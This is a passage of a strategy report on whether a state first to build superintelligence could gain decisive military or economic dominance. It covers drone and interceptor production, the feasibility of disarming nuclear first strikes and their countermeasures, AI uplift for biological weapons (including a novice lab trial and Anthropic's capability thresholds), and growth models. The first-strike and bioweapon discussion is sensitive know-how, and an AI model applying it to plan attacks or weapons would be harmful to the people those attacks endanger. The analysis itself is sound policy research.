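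The Second World War shows how fast production can grow without AI. American factories built fewer than 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, roughly a sevenfold increase. To achieve this, the government stopped most civilian car production, and the country already had many unemployed workers and idle machines.

Production of small drones has grown even faster. Ukrainian companies made very few of them before 2022. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million drones a year, and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army bought about 50,000 a year and hoped to buy at least a million within two or three years. If a country making 4 million drones a year quadrupled its output every year, it would reach a billion after four years. Aschenbrenner's "billions of drones" are conceivable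 with rapid but not miraculous growth, if the supply of batteries, motors and explosives kept pace.

Interceptors are more complicated weapons, and Aschenbrenner imagines millions of them. Lockheed Martin makes the PAC-3 MSE, the main American interceptor for Patriot air defence batteries. In January 2026 the company agreed with the Pentagon to raise production capacity from about 600 to 2,000 a year under a seven-year plan. At 2,000 a year, the first million would take 500 years, so almost all of them would have to come from factories of a kind that doesn't yet exist.

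RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* helps assess what this production would be worth by examining the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. AI could help either side in each contest. Better sensors make it easier to find a tank, for example, but AI can also design better decoys. Cheap autonomous weapons would probably favour quantity, because an army could afford to lose many of them and would need fewer trained people for each.

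The country with the factories has the advantage in quantity, and for small drones that is China. Its companies dominate the world market for commercial drones and make many of the parts in Ukrainian and Russian drones. If an American superintelligence invented a much better drone and Chinese spies stole the design, China might be the first to build a million of them.

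## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival

A state with millions of good drones might win every battle against China or Russia and still be unable to stop the loser from destroying its cities with nuclear weapons. To be safe from retaliation, it would have to destroy those weapons in a surprise attack, cut them off from the people who give the launch orders, or shoot them down in flight.

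### How a leader might try

A disarming first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours (Pimpale 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). The hardest part of such a strike is finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, which are safe mainly because there is so much ocean and forest to search. Satellites, radars and undersea microphones collect more data than human analysts can study before a launcher moves, but an AI system could study all of it at once and pick out signs too faint for a person to notice. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence could find even today's quietest submarines this way.

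Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that technology was making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable, and concluded that the United States should improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own. Carr and MacDonald, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that improvements in many technologies did not amount to a dramatically new era. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were in danger.

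That objection is strong for the American submarine fleet, which is very quiet and has two oceans to hide in. It is weaker for China's, which is smaller and noisier and has to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific. The same advance in sensors could therefore threaten China's submarines years before it threatened American ones.

Ukraine carried out a crude version of the drone sabotage Aschenbrenner describes in June 2025, when its agents smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several airfields. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack shows that a much weaker country can hit part of a nuclear force by surprise. But the bombers were parked in the open, and the attack did not damage Russia's silos, mobile missiles or submarines.

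A leader could also attack the system that carries orders to the weapons. If it could block every launch order for a few hours, it would have more time to destroy the weapons themselves.

Missile defence would then only have to deal with whatever survived. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He does not say where they would be based, but one possibility is orbit. From there, they could hit a missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its engine is burning brightly and before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile in time. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched together would take about 16,000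 orbiting interceptors, or 1,600 for each missile.

"Thousands of interceptors" per missile is therefore close to what a shield in orbit would need. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, stopping 400 missiles launched together from one region would take 640,000. An industrial explosion might supply them, but the leader would have to launch another 1,600 for each missile the rival added in that region. The rival could also watch the shield being assembled and attack the satellites before there were enough of them.

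### Fearon's reply

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming strike. The attacker would have to destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers that might be hidden or already in the air, and buried stores of spare weapons. This would take thousands of steps, each depending on sensors, missiles or people working as planned. Replacing the people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail.

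The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation. Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, which is just as complicated but runs every day, so its operators can learn from failures. A first strike would happen only once, so nobody could check an AI's simulation of it against real cases. Even if the AI's estimate of success were right, the government would have no good way to know.

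The attacker could test some parts of the attack in advance, however. In 1978 the American submarine USS *Batfish* secretly followed a Soviet missile submarine for more than six weeks. A government that had tracked every enemy submarine for years without losing one would have good evidence that it could find them. It would know much less about whether it could destroy them all within the same few minutes, or what the surviving officers would do next.

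Fearon thinks governments could protect their command systems by air-gapping them more strictly than they do now. Some orders have to travel by radio, but the sender and receiver could combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper, which no hacker could steal from a computer. A cyber attack would also disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

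Cutting a rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent a launch. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes Perimetr, a Soviet system designed to automatically give officers in the field the authority to launch if leaders could not be reached after an attack. Russian media say it still exists. An attacker that cut Moscow's communications could therefore trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

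Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse physical and engineering obstacles than a first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. Cheap decoys can multiply the objects a defender has to track. If an attacker worried that the defender's AI would hijack its missiles' communications, it could program the missiles beforehand and never contact them again, though Fearon admits that this would be dangerous.

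States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might also hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. Hiding them would carry a serious risk of discovery, theft or accident, so a government would probably try it only if it no longer trusted its missiles to get through. A perfect missile shield would give rivals that reason to try, and the state that built it could never be sure that none of them had hidden a weapon successfully.

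How well these countermeasures work depends on how long they take. Andrew Lim, a colleague of Fearon's, suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. That might protect them from forces hunting them at sea, but it would take years. If the leader went from ordinary AI to being able to carry out a disarming first strike in months, its rival would have to rely on measures it could take quickly, such as sending more submarines to sea and scattering its launchers.

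### What better computers cannot do

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, examined AI and first strikes in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Fearon draws on his argument about sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science rule out the sensor fusion needed for a perfect first strike, however good the AI is and possibly even with quantum computers.

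Tracking vehicles by satellite can be hard even when there are only a few. Suppose three satellites photograph the same area one after another, and each photograph shows ten identical trucks. To follow the trucks, an analyst has to match those in the first photograph with those in the second and third, and there are about 13 trillion ways to do so. With twenty trucks there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways, too many for any computer to check.

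An analyst would not need to check them all, because most of the matches are absurd. A truck cannot travel 500 kilometres in a minute, so a good program would skip any match that required it to. Computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every matching problem of this kind, but many real cases are much easier than the worst ones. Simplified versions of protein folding are also extremely hard in theory, but AI systems predict the shapes of most proteins well.

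However, an army can design its decoys and movements to produce the cases a computer finds hardest, whereas proteins were not designed to confuse one. Geist therefore expects AI to help states hide forces as well as find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his suggestion that AI could act as a "fog of war machine". A state could use it to generate false radio traffic, move dummy launchers convincingly, or find images that fool its enemy's software.

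At workshops that RAND held in 2017, AI and nuclear experts disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. In one session, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could, according to Geist and Lohn. Another group, which included a prominent expert on training AI systems to produce convincing fakes, thought that most forms of machine learning were inherently open to such deception, so states could use fakes to hide their launchers. Participants at a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. All of them were considering AI as it might exist by 2040, not necessarily superintelligence, which might be harder to fool.

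In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon identify limits that no increase in intelligence would remove. They draw these limits from physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. The physical limits seem more dependable for nuclear deterrence. A superintelligence might find a shortcut through a hard calculation, but it could not recover information that no sensor had collected. If the sound of a submarine fades completely into the noise of the sea before it reaches a microphone, a better program will not find it in the recording. The leader would have to build more microphones or a different kind of sensor and put them in the right places.

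### Sixty-six targets

A disarming strike would have to destroy every target in a rival's nuclear force. Suppose there are 66 targets, including submarines, mobile launchers and air bases. If the attacker destroys each with independent probability p, the chance that none survives is p⁶⁶.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 6.6 |
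| 95% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 52% | 0.66 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 0.07 |
| 99.985% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of success against each of 66 targets would have only a slightly better than even chance of succeeding against all of them. To raise that chance to 99 percent, its failure rate against each target would have to be no more than about 1 in 6,600. Russia and China each have more than 66 targets, and one missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

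The formula for nuclear first strikes in the first section of this report shows roughly how these odds affect a decision to attack. With the same illustrative losses (100 from retaliation and 1 from making the attempt), a 52 percent chance of success requires a prize worth about 94. At 99 percent, a prize worth about 2 is enough. So the last fraction of a percent in the chance of success against each target turns an attack that almost nothing could justify into one that might tempt a ruthless government.

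In reality the results would be correlated. The same sensor network might find all the submarines, and one software flaw might disable every launcher of a certain type. Suppose the 66 targets fall into six groups of eleven, and the attacker destroys either all or none of each group. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each group, the chance that nothing survives is 94 percent, compared with 52 percent if the results for all 66 targets were independent. If the attack destroys either all 66 targets or none, the chance is 99 percent.

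The average number of survivors is 0.66 in all of these cases. Shared causes make complete success more likely, but they also make failure much worse. A failed attack usually leaves one or two targets if they are independent, but if everything depends on a single cause, it leaves all 66 and the attacker faces the rival's whole arsenal.

Shared causes can also lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose its AI estimates a 99.985 percent chance of success against each target, but there is a 5 percent chance of a mistake that affects the whole plan, such as failing to recognise a type of decoy. The chance of complete success drops from 99 to 94 percent, and no improvement in the weapons will raise it above 95. The strongest version of Fearon's point about testing is that a government could perhaps measure how often its missiles hit, but would struggle to show that an untested plan had less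 than a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake.

The outcomes may also depend on one another, because the first attacks can warn the remaining targets. If the attacker attacks six targets before the other sixty are alerted, and its chance of success against each of those sixty then drops from 99 to 95 percent, its chance of complete success falls to about 4 percent.

Nuclear states can use this arithmetic when they design their forces. Several different kinds of weapon, communication system and hiding place protect them better than a larger number of one kind, because a single discovery is less likely to expose them all. The United States, Russia and China already divide their nuclear weapons among land, sea and air.

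Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose one submarine survives and launches 40 warheads, the defender fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The defender would have about a 94 percent chance of stopping all 40. More interceptors would improve the odds further, but only if their failures were independent. If none of them could tell a warhead from a good decoy, firing a thousand at each warhead might work little better than firing four.

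### Arguing about unlimited powers

Aschenbrenner's list of methods ends with technologies that nobody has thought of yet, such as a way to remotely deactivate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Fearon objects that this kind of argument has no limits. He compares it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. One person proposes that AI could hack into the command system, and another answers that the owner could disconnect it. The first then proposes that AI could brainwash the officers. Fearon replies that he does not know what anyone could do about that, but that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

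He says that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Trying to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their argument concerns humans losing control of AI, but it also applies to first strikes. They also suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

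Fearon's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. Someone in 1900 who listed the ways to destroy a city would not have included splitting atoms. But not knowing of a method is no reason to think that one exists, or that a superintelligence would find it within the months or years of its owner's lead. The gorilla comparison also leaves out the most important feature of the problem, which is that a nuclear rival can retaliate, whereas gorillas have never been able to destroy a human city.

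How seriously a government should take the possibility of an unknown kind of attack depends on what it is deciding. A government deciding how to protect its arsenal should take even a small chance of such an attack seriously, because losing the arsenal would be disastrous. A government considering a first strike would need a specific method and enough evidence that it would work to justify risking its own cities. Rendall and colleagues' argument is therefore a much better reason to prepare for surprise attacks than to expect the first owner of superintelligence to disarm everyone else.

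Fearon does not need to rule out every new weapon to reach his main conclusion, but he does need the leader to remain uncertain. If a superintelligence had correctly predicted the surprising results of thousands of experiments, its owners might trust its prediction about a war even without a test. That trust might not be justified, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the AI, and a good record in chemistry would be little evidence of how well it could see through the deception.

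### When a rival only fears a first strike

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike is impossible. A rival often has to guess whether the leader could destroy its arsenal. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that works, perhaps because the rival still has weapons and a reason to use them soon.

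Launching first is rarely a good way out, even for a frightened government. It would bring certain retaliation in order to avoid an attack that might never come. But a government has other ways to protect its weapons:

- It can put them on high alert and send them out of their bases, which may look like preparation for an attack.
- It can let more officers launch without orders from the capital, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely.
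- It can plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, which leaves only minutes to find out whether the report is true.

These measures are quick and cheap compared with building new submarines, so a state that suddenly fell behind would probably use them first. Russia has already moved in this direction. According to Geist and Lohn, it once planned to retire its large silo-based missiles and depend more on mobile ones. Its leaders then came to fear that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and it developed a new silo missile, the Sarmat. The silos would be unlikely to survive an attack, so Russia would probably have to launch the missiles while the attack was under way.

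A false alarm on 26 September 1983 showed the danger of relying on warning. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, probably because sunlight on clouds resembled missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. If he had believed that American AI could find every Soviet weapon and silence every command post, a few missiles might have looked like the beginning of a clever attack. An officer who believed this could also mistake a broken radio for the first sign of a cyber attack.

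Fear on one side also creates fear on the other. The leader may have no plan to attack, but if it sees its rival preparing to launch at short notice, it may think that striking first would limit the damage. The rival can foresee this and become more afraid. Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely and thinks a nuclear exchange is more likely to result from mutual fear in a severe crisis or early in a war.

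Conventional weapons could make the problem worse. A threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe, but a threat to sink submarines with ordinary torpedoes or sabotage launchers with drones is much more credible. Geist and Lohn think that such a threat could either force the rival to give in or lead to nuclear war. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI-guided weapons might hit infrastructure connected to nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. He says that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though an Indian officer denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, but this one case is weak evidence of how a government would act if it expected an attack on the rest of its arsenal.

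AI inside a state's own command system could add to the pressure. Kimball reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all adding AI tools to nuclear command and control to process information faster. He worries that commanders will have less time to think and will trust confident AI output over their own doubts. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think deterrence will probably survive AI, but they said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times.

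The fear could spread beyond the two states concerned. The United States wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power such as North Korea, and Geist and Lohn point out that Russia and China worry that the same technology could become good enough to find theirs.

### What the leader could still demand

If nuclear deterrence holds, the leader cannot conquer a nuclear rival or force it to give up anything it considers vital. Fearon thinks new ways of using AI to harm another country's people from a distance would change little between states that can already destroy each other's cities.

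The leader in superintelligence would have much more power over countries without nuclear weapons. The main limit on that power would be the protection of a nuclear ally, which is often doubtful. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel safe. The leader could exploit such doubts by pressuring a rival's allies while leaving the rival's own territory alone.

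The leading state could also press a nuclear rival over smaller matters. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize disputed territory that its opponent valued but would not risk nuclear war to keep. Cyber attacks and the loss of trade could also hurt the rival, but the leader would have to keep the damage well below the point at which the rival feared for its survival, and neither side would know exactly where that was. A dispute over Taiwan would be especially dangerous, because China and the United States might each think the other cared less about it.

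Finally, the leader might win concessions because rivals feared that it could disarm them. Geist and Lohn note that it could do this without making a threat, if its rivals were frightened enough to avoid a confrontation. But to frighten them, the leader would have to let them learn something about its capability, and they could then change their codes, move their submarines or build more decoys. Keeping the capability secret would preserve the chance of a successful strike but win no concessions. A capability that still worked after rivals learned of it, such as an effective missile shield, would be far more useful for coercion, but it would be the hardest to build before they noticed.

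## Biotechnology

A government that could not safely disarm its nuclear rivals might still gain power through biology. Claims that superintelligence would bring dominance often fail to distinguish between three gains: faster medicine and industrial biology, better defence against disease, and new biological weapons. These draw on much of the same science, but the leading country could keep some to itself more easily than others, and some would be worth more to it if other countries had them too.

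### Faster medicine and industrial biology

So far, AI has saved biologists the most time at the start of a project. Protein engineers used to need months to design a protein that binds to a chosen target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Specialised programs cut this to days or weeks of expert work, and general models such as Claude now help less experienced people do this work. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

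A newly designed drug is still a long way from being sold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But five years after AlphaFold's 2020 breakthrough, the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only entering early clinical trials. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Tech Brew (2025) that it was too early to judge them, and that even very successful design tools would leave "90 steps" between a new drug and the market.

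Some of the steps in developing a drug are paperwork, which AI can shorten greatly. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, writes that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and that documents and data processing commonly take up years of that. Anthropic said that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. If paperwork took up three years of a twelve-year project and AI removed all of it, the drug would still take nine years. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients. For example, a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks has to run until enough people have had heart attacks for doctors to compare the groups.

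Industrial biology can also take years to move from the laboratory to large-scale production. In 2006 a team led by the Berkeley chemist Jay Keasling reported that it had engineered yeast to make an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin, which had until then come from a plant. The French company Sanofi began large-scale production only in 2013. A superintelligence could probably have shortened those seven years, but it would still have had to wait for yeast to grow, and yeast often behaves differently in a large tank than in a flask.

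### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had given the AI five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told it to look for interesting new ones in genetic databases. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected the system could be a new way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

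Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group noticed the pattern more than a year before Anthropic did. The group had used Claude for much of its work and had shown Claude unpublished drafts, and Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

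The gap between 21 hours and four years does not show that AI is more than a thousand times as fast, because Mestre's group did much more in that time than search a database, and outsiders cannot tell how much help the AI had. Anthropic also does not yet know what the enzymes do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said that they did not demonstrate gene editing. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, to cut DNA at a place of their choice, but regulators did not approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023, eleven years later. Even if Anthropic is right about everything, its AI saved weeks or months at the start of a process that can take that long.

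The dispute also suggests that biological discoveries are hard to keep exclusive. If Claude found the system without help, it rediscovered a small group's unpublished finding, and a rival's AI could later rediscover the leader's findings in the same way. If Mestre's suspicion is right, a company whose AI the whole world uses could learn its customers' secrets, which would give an advantage to the country that controlled the company. But customers can leave, and Mestre told the newspaper that he was winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models.

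### Who would keep the medical gains

AI companies are selling these tools as widely as they can. Denmark's Novo Nordisk and France's Sanofi both use a model from the American company Anthropic. OpenAI has a competing model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, whose early users include Amgen and Moderna, according to R&D World. The drugs spread too, because a company that patents a drug has to publish how to make it, and a hostile government can ignore the patent.

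A government could ban its companies from selling the model or the drugs abroad, but it would lose income and goodwill, and foreign chemists could still analyse any dose that crossed the border. Hospitals that can run large trials, regulators who decide quickly and factories with experienced staff are harder to copy than drugs. A country that had these could stay ahead in medicine for decades without being the first to build superintelligence. Even with a model a year behind the best, it might bring more drugs into use than the country with the best model.

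### Defence against disease

A country is safer when its neighbours can stop epidemics, so the leader might want to share its advantage in this area. By 29 May 2026, the World Health Organization had reported more than 1,000 confirmed and suspected Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including more than 200 deaths. Scientists there had sequenced the virus and urgently needed to know whether existing tests and treatments would still work against it. According to Anthropic, they had to click through a website and set complicated filters by hand to begin comparing the virus with older strains. An AI agent could do that work, and people in every country would benefit from a quicker answer.

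Covid offers a rough test of whether a leading country could monopolise a vaccine. By early 2021, developers in the United States, Germany, Britain, Russia and China all had one in use. The lead in messenger RNA vaccines, the newest kind, lasted longer. Chinese regulators did not approve a domestic one until March 2023, more than two years after American regulators authorised the first. This lead gave the United States little leverage over China, whose government preferred long lockdowns and its own vaccines of older types to importing American ones for its people.

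A superintelligence might open a much wider gap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect defenders to stay behind attackers, because cures take a long time to develop and a disease spreads in the meantime. Scientists have been looking for an HIV vaccine for about forty years without success. But some defences do not depend on knowing the disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and indoor far-ultraviolet lamps. A country with robot factories could make these in huge quantities and be much safer than its rivals for some years, though other countries could copy most of them once they had such factories.

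### Why a contagious weapon is hard to use

Armed forces have rarely used biological weapons in modern times. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says there seems to be no agreed explanation, but he mentions deterrence, arms control and the difficulty of protecting one's own population from disease.

The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme to develop biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. The programme won it no known concessions from other countries, because a government cannot threaten people with a weapon it denies having. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

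A contagious weapon has a further weakness as a tool of coercion. Threats work best when the victim can end the harm by giving in, but nobody can call off an epidemic. It would spread to the attacker's allies and trading partners, and probably to the attacker's own cities. It would also work slowly, so a nuclear-armed victim would have time to find out who was responsible and retaliate. AI might in theory help design a disease that affected only some people, but Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would make this hard to do well.

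A threat to release a disease would be far more useful to a state that alone had a vaccine or cure, because its own people would be safer and it could offer the cure to a victim that gave in. However, its protection would have to be extremely good. If a country of 340 million people vaccinated 95 percent of them with a vaccine that worked in 95 percent of cases, about 33 million people would still be unprotected, even if the disease did not change as it spread. Vaccinating a whole country against a disease that nobody had would also be very hard to hide, and a rival's scientists could begin to copy the vaccine as soon as they obtained a dose.

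A general ability to stop any epidemic within weeks would be a more serious source of power, because the leader would not have to prepare for one particular disease. Other countries might depend on the leader for treatment in every outbreak, and it could ask for concessions in return. Rivals would have trouble telling whether it was protecting itself or preparing to attack. But it would need tests that gave reliable answers in days and factories that could supply hundreds of millions of doses almost at once, and it would have to accept the risk of giving people medicines without long trials. Nuclear rivals could still retaliate against a biological attack, so even this ability would not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

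### Small groups

Fearon is more worried about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. He writes that if AI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Such people may have no territory to lose and may not care whether they survive, so the threats that restrain governments would not deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss biology under terrorism and do not include it in their list of possible superweapons.

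"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had university-trained scientists and a great deal of money, though the paper describes its expertise as limited. Its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, which suggests that practical laboratory skill was a serious obstacle then. Experiments can help determine how far AI removes that obstacle.

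Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial so far. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

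The trial is weaker evidence of safety than those percentages suggest. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When the team pooled all the tasks after the trial, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably did not greatly expand what a novice could do in eight weeks, but they may have helped a little. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

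Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has kept special safeguards on its strongest models since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people with basic technical training significant help of this kind. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

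This is consistent with the trial. Novices using 2025 models struggled with laboratory work, whereas a well-resourced team already has people who can do that work and may benefit more from expert advice. Anthropic's judgement is newer but much harder for outsiders to check, and it is already out of date as a guide to the best models. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi described Claude Fable 5.2 as a recent release in *AI #195*. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using any 2026 model.

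Wider access would hurt the leading country along with everyone else, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Fearon compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, where the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. He expects biology to be much harder to control, because scientists gain so much from open access and inspectors would struggle to spot prohibited work. Requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what customers request is a partial measure. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, the United States now has a national policy for such screening. A determined buyer could still look for a supplier in a country without one.

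Biotechnology would therefore give the leading country an advantage and leave all countries vulnerable, but the vulnerability would probably last longer. The leader would probably earn a great deal from medicine and have a healthier population for some years, until rivals bought, copied or rediscovered its advances. It would remain exposed to any small group that learned to start an epidemic, unless it could stop one faster than the disease spread.

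## Economic growth and space

Medicine is only a small part of an economy, and a country with superintelligence could gain in every other industry too. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's, it might come to dominate the world without attacking or threatening anyone.

### How growth could feed on itself

In an ordinary economy, people spend part of each year's output on new machines, but machines need workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. A factory owner who keeps buying lathes without hiring anyone will soon have more lathes than the workers can run. Robots run by a good enough AI would remove this limit, because factories could make the workers as well as the machines. More output would pay for more robots, which would produce more output.

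In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate roughly how quickly a robot worker could pay for itself. A robot can work about five times as many hours as a person, so one that replaced an employee on $50,000 a year could do about $250,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes today's wages, but millions of robots competing for the same jobs would lower the price of their work. Robots would probably get cheaper too, as solar panels have. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

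*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast a whole economy could grow if machines did all the work but technology otherwise stayed the same. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The results below are for factories that run day and night except for normal maintenance. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Growth in a year | Time for output to double |
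|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 120% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 101% | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 80% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same method and also finds that physical output would double roughly every year. But the estimate is for an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of American output to about 17 percent, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects would take several years.

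Growth might also speed up as an economy got bigger. The research group Forethought, where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The first initially grows at 10 percent a year and the second at 5 percent. After five years the first has three times the output of the second, and after nine years it has eleven times. After ten years the equation gives the first country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before some resource runs out.

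Aschenbrenner's claim in Situational Awareness is less extreme. He thinks growth could plausibly reach "the 10s of percent a year" and that the leaders' GDP would far exceed everyone else's within a decade at most. He concedes that nobody knows how much friction could slow this down.

### How long it would take to outgrow the world

A country's share of world output depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else. If its output starts at R₀ times that of the rest of the world combined, the time it needs to reach a ratio of R is:

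t = ln(R / R₀) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r))

Here g is the country's yearly growth rate and r is the rest of the world's. The table is for a country that starts with 25 percent of world output, about the American share at market exchange rates, so R₀ is one third. China's economy is larger than America's when output is adjusted for differences in prices.

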